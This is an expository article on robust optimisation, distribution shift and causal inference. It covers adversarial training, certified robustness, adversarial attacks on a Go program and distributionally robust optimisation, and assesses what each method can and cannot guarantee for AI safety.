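# Robust Optimisation and Causal Inference for Robustness to Perturbations: Scope and Limits for AI Safety

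## What does it mean for a system to be robust to a perturbation?

Robust optimisation and causal inference are both used to build models that keep working when conditions change. Robust optimisation trains a model for the worst case within a stated set of changes. Causal methods look for relations between variables that stay the same when other parts of the process that generates the data change, and base the model's predictions on those relations. Each protects only against changes that someone has described, either as a set of possible inputs and data distributions or as alterations to a causal model.

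A perturbation here is any change between the conditions in which a system is trained and those in which it is used. Many systems that did well in testing have failed under perturbations. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) collects several cases. One model diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays partly by picking up irrelevant details, such as hooks at the edges of the images. Another matched certified ophthalmologists at grading diabetic eye disease during training, but could not grade many of the photographs taken in Thai clinics, where the lighting was poor. Both models lacked robustness, but in different ways that the word "robustness" alone does not distinguish.

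### The three parts of a robustness claim

In ordinary speech robustness belongs to a single thing: a coffee machine is robust if it rarely breaks. Freiesleben and Grote treat it as a relation instead. A claim of robustness must name a property that has to hold (they call it the target), the changes under which it has to hold (a "modifier" and the range of values it may take, its domain), and the loss that users will tolerate. They write the definition as

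$$d_T\big(T,\; T\mid do(M)=m\big)\;\le\;\alpha_T \qquad\text{for every } m\in D_M .$$

Here $T$ is the target, $M$ the modifier, $D_M$ its domain, $d_T$ a measure of how far the target has moved, and $\alpha_T$ the tolerance. The notation $do(M)=m$ means that someone sets $M$ to the value $m$, rather than waiting for it to take that value.

Suppose $T$ is a diagnostic model's accuracy, $M$ is the X-ray machine, $D_M$ is a list of five machines, and $\alpha_T$ is two percentage points. The claim is then that accuracy changes by no more than two percentage points on images from any of these five machines. A hospital can test this claim, whereas "the model is robust" is too vague to test.

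The definition gives every member of the domain equal weight, so a claim of robustness across five machines is false if performance shifts beyond the tolerance on just one, even one the hospital rarely uses. An estimate of uncertainty would give that rare case little weight. The claim does not cover a sixth machine. The right tolerance depends on the use, and Freiesleben and Grote would set a much smaller tolerance for a clinical model than for a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers. Because the definition concerns only change from a starting point, a model that performs badly everywhere can satisfy it. Freiesleben and Grote therefore regard good performance under training conditions as a precondition for asking about robustness.

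Freiesleben and Grote think it generally makes little sense for the domain to include everything, since any model's performance drops under some deployment conditions. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness assessment under the European Union's AI Act, reports that the existing harmonised standard for neural networks describes robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". The paper objects that a system robust in one context may not be robust in another. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) requires auditors to have a specific claim before they weigh any evidence. The claim must state the system, the behaviour with its acceptance criterion (such as a minimum accuracy), and the condition under which they evaluate it.

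### Risk and ordinary training

Most of the methods that follow take prediction error as the property to protect. A model receives inputs $X$, such as a patient's age and test results, and predicts an outcome $Y$, such as whether the patient has a disease. A distribution $P$ gives the probability of each combination of inputs and outcome. The training distribution $P_0$ is the one that produced the training data, and the deployment distribution is the one the model meets in use. A loss function $\ell$ scores each error. The risk of a model with parameters $\theta$ is its expected loss under a given distribution:

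$$R_P(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(X,Y;\theta)\big].$$

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the $n$ training examples, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$. Developers then usually test the model on examples held back at random from the same data. This test can reveal that the model has only memorised its training examples, but not that the deployment distribution differs from $P_0$, because the held-back examples also come from $P_0$.

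*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows the gap in a real case. A large American online retailer wanted to predict which customers would stop buying within a year. It trained models on customers who had joined before its first "buy one, get two free" campaign and used them on customers who joined afterwards. The probability that the model ranked a randomly chosen departing customer above a randomly chosen loyal one fell from 0.729 to 0.676 for a neural network, and from 0.736 to 0.686 for a model built from decision trees. The newer customers had different characteristics, and one of the strongest signals had also changed sign. Large email discounts were associated with leaving among the earlier customers, but with staying among the later ones.

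### Five places where a perturbation can enter

The retailer faced two kinds of change at once. A hospital model from *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) helps distinguish them. The model uses a patient's age, whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test, and the test result, if there is one, to estimate whether the patient has a disease.

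The smallest kind of perturbation changes a single input. For example, a nurse mistypes one digit of a test result, or an attacker alters a scan too slightly for any radiologist to notice. One record is wrong, but the patient population and the medical facts are unchanged. We can sometimes prove that limited changes of this kind will not change the model's output. Such a proof is called a certificate.

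A perturbation can also alter how often each kind of input occurs. Suppose the hospital takes over a retirement community. Its patients become older, but a patient of a given age with given results is as likely to be ill as before. This is an X-shift, or covariate shift, because $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y\mid X)$ does not. Clinical researchers call it a change in case mix. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, explain why such a shift can still make a model's predictions worse. With unlimited data and some overlap between the two populations, a model would recover the right relation everywhere. With a finite sample, it fits best for the kinds of patients who are common in the training data, and after the shift most patients may be of kinds that were rare there.

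A Y|X-shift changes the relation between records and disease, so patients with identical records have a different chance of disease than before. Unrecorded factors are a common reason. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, gives the example of lifestyle and socioeconomic status, which affect how common a disease is, vary from place to place and often do not appear in the data. Such a shift can mean that no single model does well in both places, because the best prediction for the same record differs between them. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an expanded version of this work, examined 172 pairs of distributions from eight tabular datasets and found Y|X-shifts to be the most common type.

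X-shift and Y|X-shift cannot always be distinguished. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows formally that the usual notion of a Y|X-shift is ill-defined where the inputs in training and deployment do not overlap. For example, if a hospital trains a model only on adults and then uses it on children, the training data do not show how the inputs relate to the outcome for a six-year-old, so it is unclear what it would mean for that relation to have stayed the same.

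A fourth kind of perturbation changes a causal mechanism, meaning the way one variable is produced by others. For example, the hospital might change its policy on who gets tested. Suppose 10% of patients have the disease, and doctors test 80% of those who have it and 20% of those who don't. A tested patient then has a 31% chance of having the disease before anyone reads the result, and an untested patient has a chance of about 3%. If the hospital starts testing 90% of patients regardless of symptoms, the chance becomes 10% for both groups. The disease is as common as before, but a model that treats a test order as a warning sign will now make wrong predictions.

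In statistical terms, the new policy has produced both an X-shift (more test orders) and a Y|X-shift (a test order is weaker evidence about the outcome). The change of mechanism is the cause of these shifts rather than a third kind of shift, and the remedy can depend on the cause. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators notice that the inputs are distributed differently and reweight the data to compensate, but this has little effect because the second hospital's monitors give different readings for the same patient. The investigators needed to calibrate the measurements, and they could not have learned this from comparing the two distributions alone.

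Finally, a system may act as well as predict. If software adjusts a patient's drug dose every hour, its performance depends on the dynamics, meaning how the patient's next state follows from the present state and the dose. A new infusion pump that delivers the drug more slowly changes those dynamics. Each dose then leads to a state other than the one the software predicted, and the software must choose the next dose from there, so errors can build up. Even a model that only predicts can alter its surroundings. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model for deciding which patients to treat first. Some groups might avoid the hospital on learning of the model, which would then be applied to a different population from the one in its training data.

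### Causal models and interventions

Talk of mechanisms stays loose until someone writes them down. A structural causal model does this with one equation for each variable, which states how the variable arises from its direct causes and from noise. Take three variables from the hospital: age $A$, disease $Y$ and test order $O$. In a diagram, one arrow runs from age to disease. A second runs from age to the test order, because doctors test older patients more readily. A third runs from disease to the test order, because sick patients have symptoms. The equations are

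$$A=\varepsilon_A,\qquad Y=f_Y(A,\varepsilon_Y),\qquad O=f_O(A,Y,\varepsilon_O),$$

where the $\varepsilon$ terms are independent noise, standing for everything the diagram leaves out.

An intervention changes one or more of these equations and leaves the others as they are. The new testing policy replaces $f_O$, taking over the retirement community changes the distribution of $\varepsilon_A$, and a vaccine would change $f_Y$.

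This independence of the parts makes the model useful for prediction. The chance of disease at a given age depends only on $f_Y$ and $\varepsilon_Y$, so it stays the same however the hospital changes its testing policy or its mix of ages. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces the observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943 and calls its proof trivial, because the outcome's own equation has not changed. The chance of disease given both age and test order can change with the testing policy, as the arithmetic above showed. A causal predictor, which uses only the direct causes of the outcome, would here use age alone. Its risk is the same under every testing policy, as Thams and colleagues note, but it leaves out whatever the test could have contributed. Its risk can also change when the vaccine is introduced, because the vaccine alters the outcome's own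 equation.

The diagram also assumes that nothing outside it affects more than one of its variables. If an unrecorded factor influenced both the inputs and the outcome, intervening on the inputs could change the observed relation between inputs and outcome, even though the outcome's equation stayed the same.

### One formula, different sets

Both approaches can take the same general form: choose the model that minimises the highest risk over a set of possible worlds. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, write it as

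$$\min_{\theta}\;\sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(X,Y;\theta)\big].$$

For each candidate $\theta$, the inner part finds the highest risk under any distribution in the set $\mathcal{P}$ ("sup" stands for supremum, the least upper bound). The outer part then selects the candidate whose highest risk is lowest. The same logic applies to perturbations of single inputs or of dynamics, except that the set contains altered inputs or altered dynamics.

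What robustness requires depends almost entirely on $\mathcal{P}$. If it contains only the training distribution, the formula reduces to minimising the training risk, which is what ordinary training approximates. If it contains every distribution, generalisation is impossible, as Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) remark in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*. Useful sets lie between these extremes. In Bühlmann's example, a researcher has data from ten countries and wants predictions for all the others, which requires some restriction on how the other countries may differ.

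*Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (2021) observes that earlier work had described such sets in one of two ways. Distributionally robust optimisation usually fixes a measure of distance $D$ between distributions and takes all those within a radius $\rho$ of the training distribution, $\mathcal{P}=\{P: D(P,P_0)\le\rho\}$. This ball, an example of an ambiguity set, requires no knowledge of how the data arose. But Shen and colleagues argue that real shifts often run in particular directions. To include one distant but plausible hospital, the ball has to grow in every direction and take in many distributions that will never occur, and guarding against those reduces accuracy.

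The causal approach fills the set with the distributions that a chosen class of interventions would generate. Such a set can extend far from the training data in one direction and hardly at all in another. Thams and colleagues build one for the testing policy by adding $\delta_1$ to the log-odds that a sick patient gets a test and $\delta_0$ to the log-odds that a healthy one does. They bound both numbers because, without limits, the worst case is an absurd policy of testing every healthy patient and no sick ones. Distance-based sets can also include this policy. In a simple version of the example, Thams and colleagues find that guarding against the worst 20% of cases, a common way to set the size of a shift, amounts to guarding against a hospital that tests only the healthy.

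A researcher can describe the set causally without assuming that the causal model is true. Christiansen and colleagues use their model only to generate test distributions, much as another researcher might use a ball of distributions. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) uses no causal model and builds the set from measured differences between two observed environments, such as two hospitals. Interpreting the resulting predictor causally requires extra assumptions about what stays constant across environments. The paper concludes that robustness and causality are separate goals, and that robustness is the weaker of the two.

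The formula finds the model with the lowest worst-case risk, but that risk may still be too high to satisfy Freiesleben and Grote's definition. Someone must compare it with the risk in training and decide whether the difference is within the tolerance.

### Robustness and safety

A system can reliably do the wrong thing. Suppose the hospital cares about illness but trains its model to predict recorded diagnoses, because those are the data it has. Patients whom doctors seldom examine will have few recorded diagnoses, so the model will rate them as low risk even when they are ill. It may do this consistently at every hospital and on every machine in its stated domain, and so pass any robustness test that scores it against recorded diagnoses. *Actionable Meta-Requirements* distinguishes robustness, the ability to maintain specified acceptable behaviour when inputs or operating conditions change,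 from safety, the extent to which a system avoids causing or contributing to harm. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, divides AI safety problems into robustness, assurance (whether people can analyse and understand the system) and specification (whether its behaviour matches what its designers intended). The hospital's error is one of specification, and a wider set $\mathcal{P}$ would not correct it, because the loss in the formula would still compare predictions with recorded diagnoses rather than with illness.

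## How does robust optimisation protect against changes to the input?

If the loss measures the right thing and the only worry is a change to a single input, such as a mistyped test result or an altered scan, robust optimisation applies its worst-case rule to a set of altered inputs.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the rule behind robust optimisation between 1939 and 1950, for decisions where nobody can put probabilities on what will happen. The rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Operations researchers applied it to planning with uncertain quantities, and robust optimisation became a field of its own in the 1970s. Suppose a hospital expects to need 100 units of blood next week but could need anywhere from 80 to 130. This range is called the uncertainty set. A planner who works from the expected number orders 100, while a robust planner orders 130 to cover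 every number in the range. Up to 50 units may be wasted, and the hospital will still run short if it needs 140. In machine learning, the uncertain quantity is usually the input.

### A classifier small enough to check by hand

A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input $x$ by a weight, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and predicts class $+1$ if the total is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. If the true class is $y$, the margin $y(w\cdot x+b)$ is positive exactly when the prediction is right. Now let every number in the input change by up to $\varepsilon$. The most damaging change moves each number by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the margin, so each weight costs $\varepsilon|w_i|$:

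$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\; y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big)\;=\;y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i| .$$

For $w=(2,-1)$, $x=(1,\,0.5)$, $b=0$ and $y=+1$, the margin is $2-0.5=1.5$. The absolute weights add up to 3, so the worst-case margin is $1.5-3\varepsilon$, and the decision stays the same for every $\varepsilon$ below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the worst input is $(0.5,\,1)$, where the total is zero. This calculation is a simple example of a certificate, because it guarantees the decision for infinitely many altered inputs without testing any of them.

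How large a change is safe depends on how we measure its size. So far we have capped the change to each number, which gives a box called an $\ell_\infty$ ball. An $\ell_2$ ball caps the straight-line length of the change, and the same decision is then safe up to $1.5/\sqrt5\approx0.67$. An $\ell_1$ ball caps the sum of the absolute changes, and the decision is then safe up to 0.75.

The formula also shows one reason robustness can reduce accuracy. A feature adds to the average margin in proportion to how strongly it differs between the classes, and the worst-case perturbation subtracts $\varepsilon|w_i|$. If the difference is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the best weight for the worst case is zero, even though the feature would help on unaltered data.

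### Adversarial training

Deep networks have no such simple formula for the worst case. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, kept Wald's rule and replaced the exact minimum with a search. They wrote the training problem as

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\,\ell(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed changes. The maximum sits inside the average because every input gets its own worst change.

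Training alternates between two steps. For each image in a batch, the inner search starts at a random point in the allowed set and makes several small moves, each in a direction that raises the network's loss, returning to the set whenever a move leaves it. The image keeps its original label. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on these altered images, as in ordinary training. After this adjustment the altered images are out of date, so the next search starts afresh. Mądry and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and let each pixel value change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Danskin's theorem justifies updating the weights at the worst input when the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss on altered images still fell consistently during training.

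Robust optimisation needs a network with more capacity than ordinary training does. Small networks were accurate with ordinary training, but when trained with robust optimisation they ended up predicting the same class for every image.

The gain over ordinary training is large. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compared two CIFAR-10 networks when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. The ordinary network classified 95.7% of unaltered images correctly and none of the attacked ones. The adversarially trained network classified 71.0% of the attacked images correctly. A standard test would not have exposed the ordinary network's weakness, because small changes of this kind take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*).

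Scores have risen considerably since the first results. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images at a limit of 8/255, and 87.3% on unaltered ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, the newest of which dates from 2024. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores every entry with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table compares the most robust model for each of three datasets with the most accurate model from ordinary training.

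| Dataset and limit per pixel value | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

Some of the gap in the last two columns comes from differences in architecture. Bunzel compared all the robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, and found that the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images from CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on those from ImageNet. Whether the added robustness justifies this loss of accuracy depends on how likely an attack is. It probably doesn't for a hospital that is worried only about typing errors.

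Some versions of the method shorten the inner search to save compute. Training can then suddenly collapse, so that the network withstands attacks found by the short search it trained on but not those found by a longer one. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports one such method that collapsed in about half its runs. With a safeguard added, none of four runs collapsed, and a small network reached 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

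### Why passing a search is weaker than a proof

A score under attack is the share of test images on which a particular search found no harmful change. The search may miss harmful changes, so the true worst-case score may be lower. Brau and colleagues note that adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss because its inner search is only approximate.

Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that the bound was close. They repeated the search on individual images, from 100,000 random starting points each, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using gradients (the directions in which the loss rises) would do much better, but they accepted that isolated inputs with much higher loss might exist.

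A CIFAR-10 comparison in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) shows how much the choice of search matters. The same model scores 60.44% under the weakest attack and 48.10% under AutoAttack.

A worse failure occurred on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues had trained a network against $\ell_\infty$ changes and found that it also seemed to resist quite long $\ell_2$ changes. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network of the same design in the same way, and it too did well against gradient-based $\ell_2$ attacks. However, its first layer had learned to discard any pixel value below a threshold. Most pixels in these images are black, so brightening one slightly had no effect on the loss, and the gradient gave the attacks no direction to search in. Tramèr and Boneh then added attacks that need only the network's outputs. These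 found harmful inputs that the gradient-based attacks had missed, and the network's accuracy against $\ell_2$ changes fell to 11.3%.

### Certificates

The best argument for robust optimisation is that, within a stated set of changes, it can establish something that no amount of ordinary testing could. If each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 photograph had to rise or fall by exactly 8, there would be $2^{3072}$ versions of the photograph, more than $10^{924}$. No test can work through them all, but a proof can cover them and everything in between. A certificate therefore does not depend on anyone's skill at searching for failures.

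For networks built from ReLU units, a common type, deciding exactly whether any allowed change to the input alters the answer is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Practical methods therefore either compute a conservative bound, which may fail to certify a safe input, or build a classifier that is easier to analyse.

Randomised smoothing takes the second route. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier $f$ and construct a new one, $g$. To classify an image, $g$ adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, passes the noisy copy to $f$, repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. Let $p$ be the probability that $f$ gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. With two classes, the answer of $g$ stays the same for every change whose $\ell_2$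 length is below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a fraction $p$ of that distribution lies. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, so $R$ is about 0.64 when $p=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.5$.

The proof asks which classifier $f$ would be the worst possible, given that it has this $p$. Altering the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The vote drops fastest if the boundary between the classes is a flat wall at right angles to the shift, with 90% of the original cloud on the winning side. After a shift of length $d$, the share still on that side is

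$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-d/\sigma\big).$$

A shift of 0.3 leaves about 75% of the vote, and a shift of 0.64 leaves half, at which point the answer can flip. Any other classifier with the same $p$ keeps at least as much of the vote, so the result holds for networks of any size or design. $R$ is also the largest radius we can guarantee without knowing more about $f$, because for any longer change, some classifier with the same $p$ has a smoothed answer that flips.

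The guarantee applies to $g$, not to the original network used alone. Because $p$ can't be computed exactly for a deep network, Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, accepting a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. More noise allows a larger radius but obscures the image. On ImageNet in 2019, their best classifier for radius 0.5 was correct on 67% of unaltered images and had certified correct answers on 49%. For their best classifier at radius 3, the figures were 44% and 12%.

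The radius of 0.64 also shows how little one certificate may say about another kind of change. Consider again the limit of 8/255 per pixel value. If all 3,072 values change by that much, the length of the change is

$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx1.74,$$

almost three times the certified radius. A viewer might not notice such a change, but the certificate does not cover it. To cover it with $\sigma=0.5$, $f$ would have to give the same answer on more than 99.97% of noisy copies. In the other direction, the certificate does cover a change of 160 (out of 255) to a single pixel value, which is far outside the box. Neither set contains the other.

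Lipschitz certificates don't need sampling. They use a number $L$ that limits how much the network's scores can change per unit of change in the input. If the highest score exceeds the next by $M$, no change with an $\ell_2$ length below $M/(\sqrt2\,L)$ can alter the answer, and checking this takes one run of the network. Ordinary networks also have a large $M$ on many images, but their $L$ is unknown or the available bound on it is too large to be useful, so designers build networks with $L=1$ from the start. These networks used to be small, but *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to between one and two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models.

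A radius of 1 allows 100 pixel values to change by 25 each. The ImageNet limit in the leaderboard table, 4/255 per value, allows changes with a length of about 6.1 on an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The certified and attacked scores for ImageNet therefore measure different things, and ranking the methods by them would be a mistake. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that certified accuracy can never exceed accuracy under attack for the same model and set. It also works with the box limits of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but still uses a seven-layer network. Certification has progressed less with transformers, the architecture behind language models. Their attention layers have no finite $L$ unless they are redesigned, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of the convolutional networks common in image recognition.

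A correct proof about a neural network may not hold when the network runs on a computer if the proof assumes exact arithmetic, because computers round numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified program that made this assumption, and offers a method that allows for rounding. Another limit is harder to remove, because a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. If the model is wrong about a scan, the certificate guarantees that it will also be wrong about every similar scan.

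### Changes outside the set

Tramèr and Boneh found a simple case in which protection against one kind of change cannot carry over to another. They considered a classification task with one strong feature, which usually equals the class ($+1$ or $-1$), and many weak features, each only slightly correlated with the class. An attacker who can change every feature by a tiny amount can reverse the correlation of all the weak features, so a robust classifier has to rely on the strong one. But if the attacker can instead make one large change, they can reverse the strong feature, and a robust classifier has to rely on the weak ones. They prove that no classifier can have an average error below one half across the two attacks, so none can do better than always giving the same answer. Real images are much more complicated, so the theorem shows that such a conflict is possible but not how often it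 arises.

Their experiments suggest that it does arise to some degree. The CIFAR-10 network that scored 71.0% against small pixel changes scored 8.7% when the attacker could instead rotate the image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels. A network trained only on rotations and shifts scored 0.0% against the pixel changes. Training on whichever kind was more damaging for each image brought the score to 65.7%.

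A developer who thinks of a second kind of change can add it to the set and keep most of the protection. But training takes more computation with each kind added, and the enlarged set still leaves out some changes. The jointly trained network, whose training covered each kind separately but never a mixture, dropped from a score of 65.7% to 56.0% when the attacker combined a weaker rotation and shift with weaker pixel changes.

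### Defending a Go program

With images, researchers can specify a limit on the size of a change. The board game Go has no such limit, because an opponent may play any legal sequence of moves. Earlier researchers had trained an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, in 97% of games by leading it to misjudge groups of stones arranged in a ring. The adversary itself lost to human amateurs. KataGo was vulnerable even though Go seems a favourable setting for robustness, since the best programs are far stronger than any human, an attacker has few options on each turn, and playing well does not fundamentally conflict with being hard to exploit.

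Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. KataGo's developer was already using the first, which started a small fraction of the program's training games from hand-written positions containing the ring pattern. The improved program never lost to the original adversary. But after Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further, using 8% as much compute as the defence, it won 92% of games. Another adversary found a different weakness, unrelated to rings, and won 91% of games when the program searched 512 steps per move, well above the level needed for superhuman play.

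The second defence was closer to adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues designed it. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained the program against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary further against the improved program. The program learned to beat every adversary from the earlier rounds. But a newly trained adversary, using less than 5% of the program's training compute, still won 81% of games when the program used 512 search steps. Increasing the search to 4,096 steps cut this adversary's win rate to 4%, but the last adversary of the nine rounds won 42% of games even at 65,536 steps.

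For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the architecture. The new program lost 78% of its games to an adversary adapted to it, again at 65,536 steps.

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. A human player can deal with one variation about as easily as another, but programs trained against some variations could not reliably handle new ones. The defences did increase the computing needed for an attack, and protecting a program against any one fixed attack took little computing. Over the nine rounds, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a much larger collection of attacks might eventually secure a Go program, if someone finds a way to generate them with less computing.

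## Which changes in the data distribution can worst-case training cover?

The defences for images and for Go prepare a model for changes to one input or one opponent. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead minimises the highest risk across a set of distributions, called the ambiguity set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a survey of the field, credits the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newspaper seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Early ambiguity sets contained every distribution with a given mean and variance. Very different distributions can share both, so these sets included many that past data would have ruled out. More recent work mostly uses balls around the training distribution, so the shifts a model can withstand depend on which distributions count as close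 to it.

### Changing the weights of the training data

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patient records. The simplest way to produce a different distribution is to keep the same records and let some count for more than others. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new distribution $Q$ is from the training distribution $P_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P_0)=\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\log\frac{Q(z)}{P_0(z)}\Big].$$

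Here $z$ is a record, including its outcome, and the ratio says how many times heavier the record has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A KL ball of radius $\rho$ contains every $Q$ whose divergence is at most $\rho$. The worst distribution in it usually has the form

$$Q^*(z)\;\propto\;P_0(z)\,e^{\ell(z;\theta)/\lambda},$$

where a larger ball means a smaller $\lambda$. If $\lambda=1$, a record with a loss of 2 ends up with $e^2\approx7.4$ times the weight of a record with no loss. Training therefore concentrates on whatever the model currently finds hard. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling* (2020) does this for deep networks by drawing hard examples more often. As the model improves on them, their loss falls and other examples take their place.

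The chi-squared divergence, $\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[(Q(z)/P_0(z)-1)^2]$, also penalises changes of weight. Its worst-case weights increase linearly with the loss rather than exponentially, and the records with the lowest loss may get zero weight.

Now suppose that 5% of the hospital's patients have kidney disease, and the hospital wants its model to work at a specialist clinic where every patient has it. The weight of each kidney patient's record must rise by a factor of 20, and the weight of every other record must drop to zero. The KL divergence of this shift is $\log 20\approx3.0$ nats, so a ball of that radius includes the clinic's distribution.

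The same ball also includes the shift to any other 5% of the data, because the divergence depends on how much the weights change, not on which records they belong to. One of the about $10^{85}$ ways to choose 50 records out of 1,000 selects the 50 with the worst labels, such as diagnoses a clerk entered wrongly. A sensible model has a high loss on these records, so the worst-case distribution is more likely to concentrate on mislabelled records than on patients from a kidney clinic.

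If the loss only counts mistakes, a model that is wrong on at least 5% of the records has a worst-case error rate of 100%, because the ball contains a distribution made up entirely of its mistakes. A ball that only has to cover a clinic where half the patients have kidney disease can be smaller, with a radius of 0.83 nats. But for any 5% of the data, this ball still contains a distribution that puts half its weight there, so a model with a 5% error rate has a worst-case error rate of 50%.

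For this loss, the worst case depends only on the model's ordinary error rate, so the model with the fewest training mistakes also has the lowest worst-case risk. Worst-case training therefore has no benefit over ordinary training. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) found that DRO with divergences of this kind can produce the classifier that best fits the training distribution. It attributed this to the losses used in classification and the excessive flexibility of the ambiguity set.

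This flexibility lets the ball include some Y|X-shifts. Duan and colleagues found that large discounts went from predicting that customers would leave to predicting that they would stay. If some of the earlier customers with large discounts stayed, giving them more weight can reproduce the reversal.

No KL ball can include a population with a group that is absent from the training data. If the hospital has never treated a child, reweighting its records cannot produce one, and the KL divergence to any population with children in it is infinite. The same is true of the chi-squared divergence as defined above. Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, remains finite when new records are added. A ball of radius 0.1 includes a population in which 10% of patients are children, but it also includes one in which 10% of the records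 are the most damaging possible. *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (2023) shows that the worst-case distribution in divergence balls of this general type can be built from only the training points and the points with the highest loss anywhere.

### The worst share of cases

If the aim is to protect subgroups, a developer can state it more directly. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average loss over the worst share $\alpha$ of cases:

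$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\max(\ell(z;\theta)-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best $\eta$ is a loss threshold that separates the worst cases from the rest. For $\alpha=5\%$, the worst-case distribution gives the worst 5% of records 20 times their normal weight and gives the others zero weight. Training adjusts the threshold and the model together, and only records with losses above the threshold affect the model.

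*Contextures* (2025) shows that the CVaR is at least as high as the risk in any group that makes up a share $\alpha$ or more of the data. Keeping the CVaR low therefore protects all such groups, even when the records don't show who belongs to which group. American lenders, for example, are generally not allowed to ask applicants about race.

CVaR still can't distinguish a neglected group from a collection of errors. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found in *DORO* that DRO performed relatively poorly and gave unstable results on large datasets where the test data came from a subpopulation of the training data. They identified sensitivity to outliers as one direct cause. A modified risk that limits the influence of likely outliers improved both performance and stability. But a record with a typing error and a record of an unusual patient can both have a high loss, so such a correction may discount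 some of the people it should protect.

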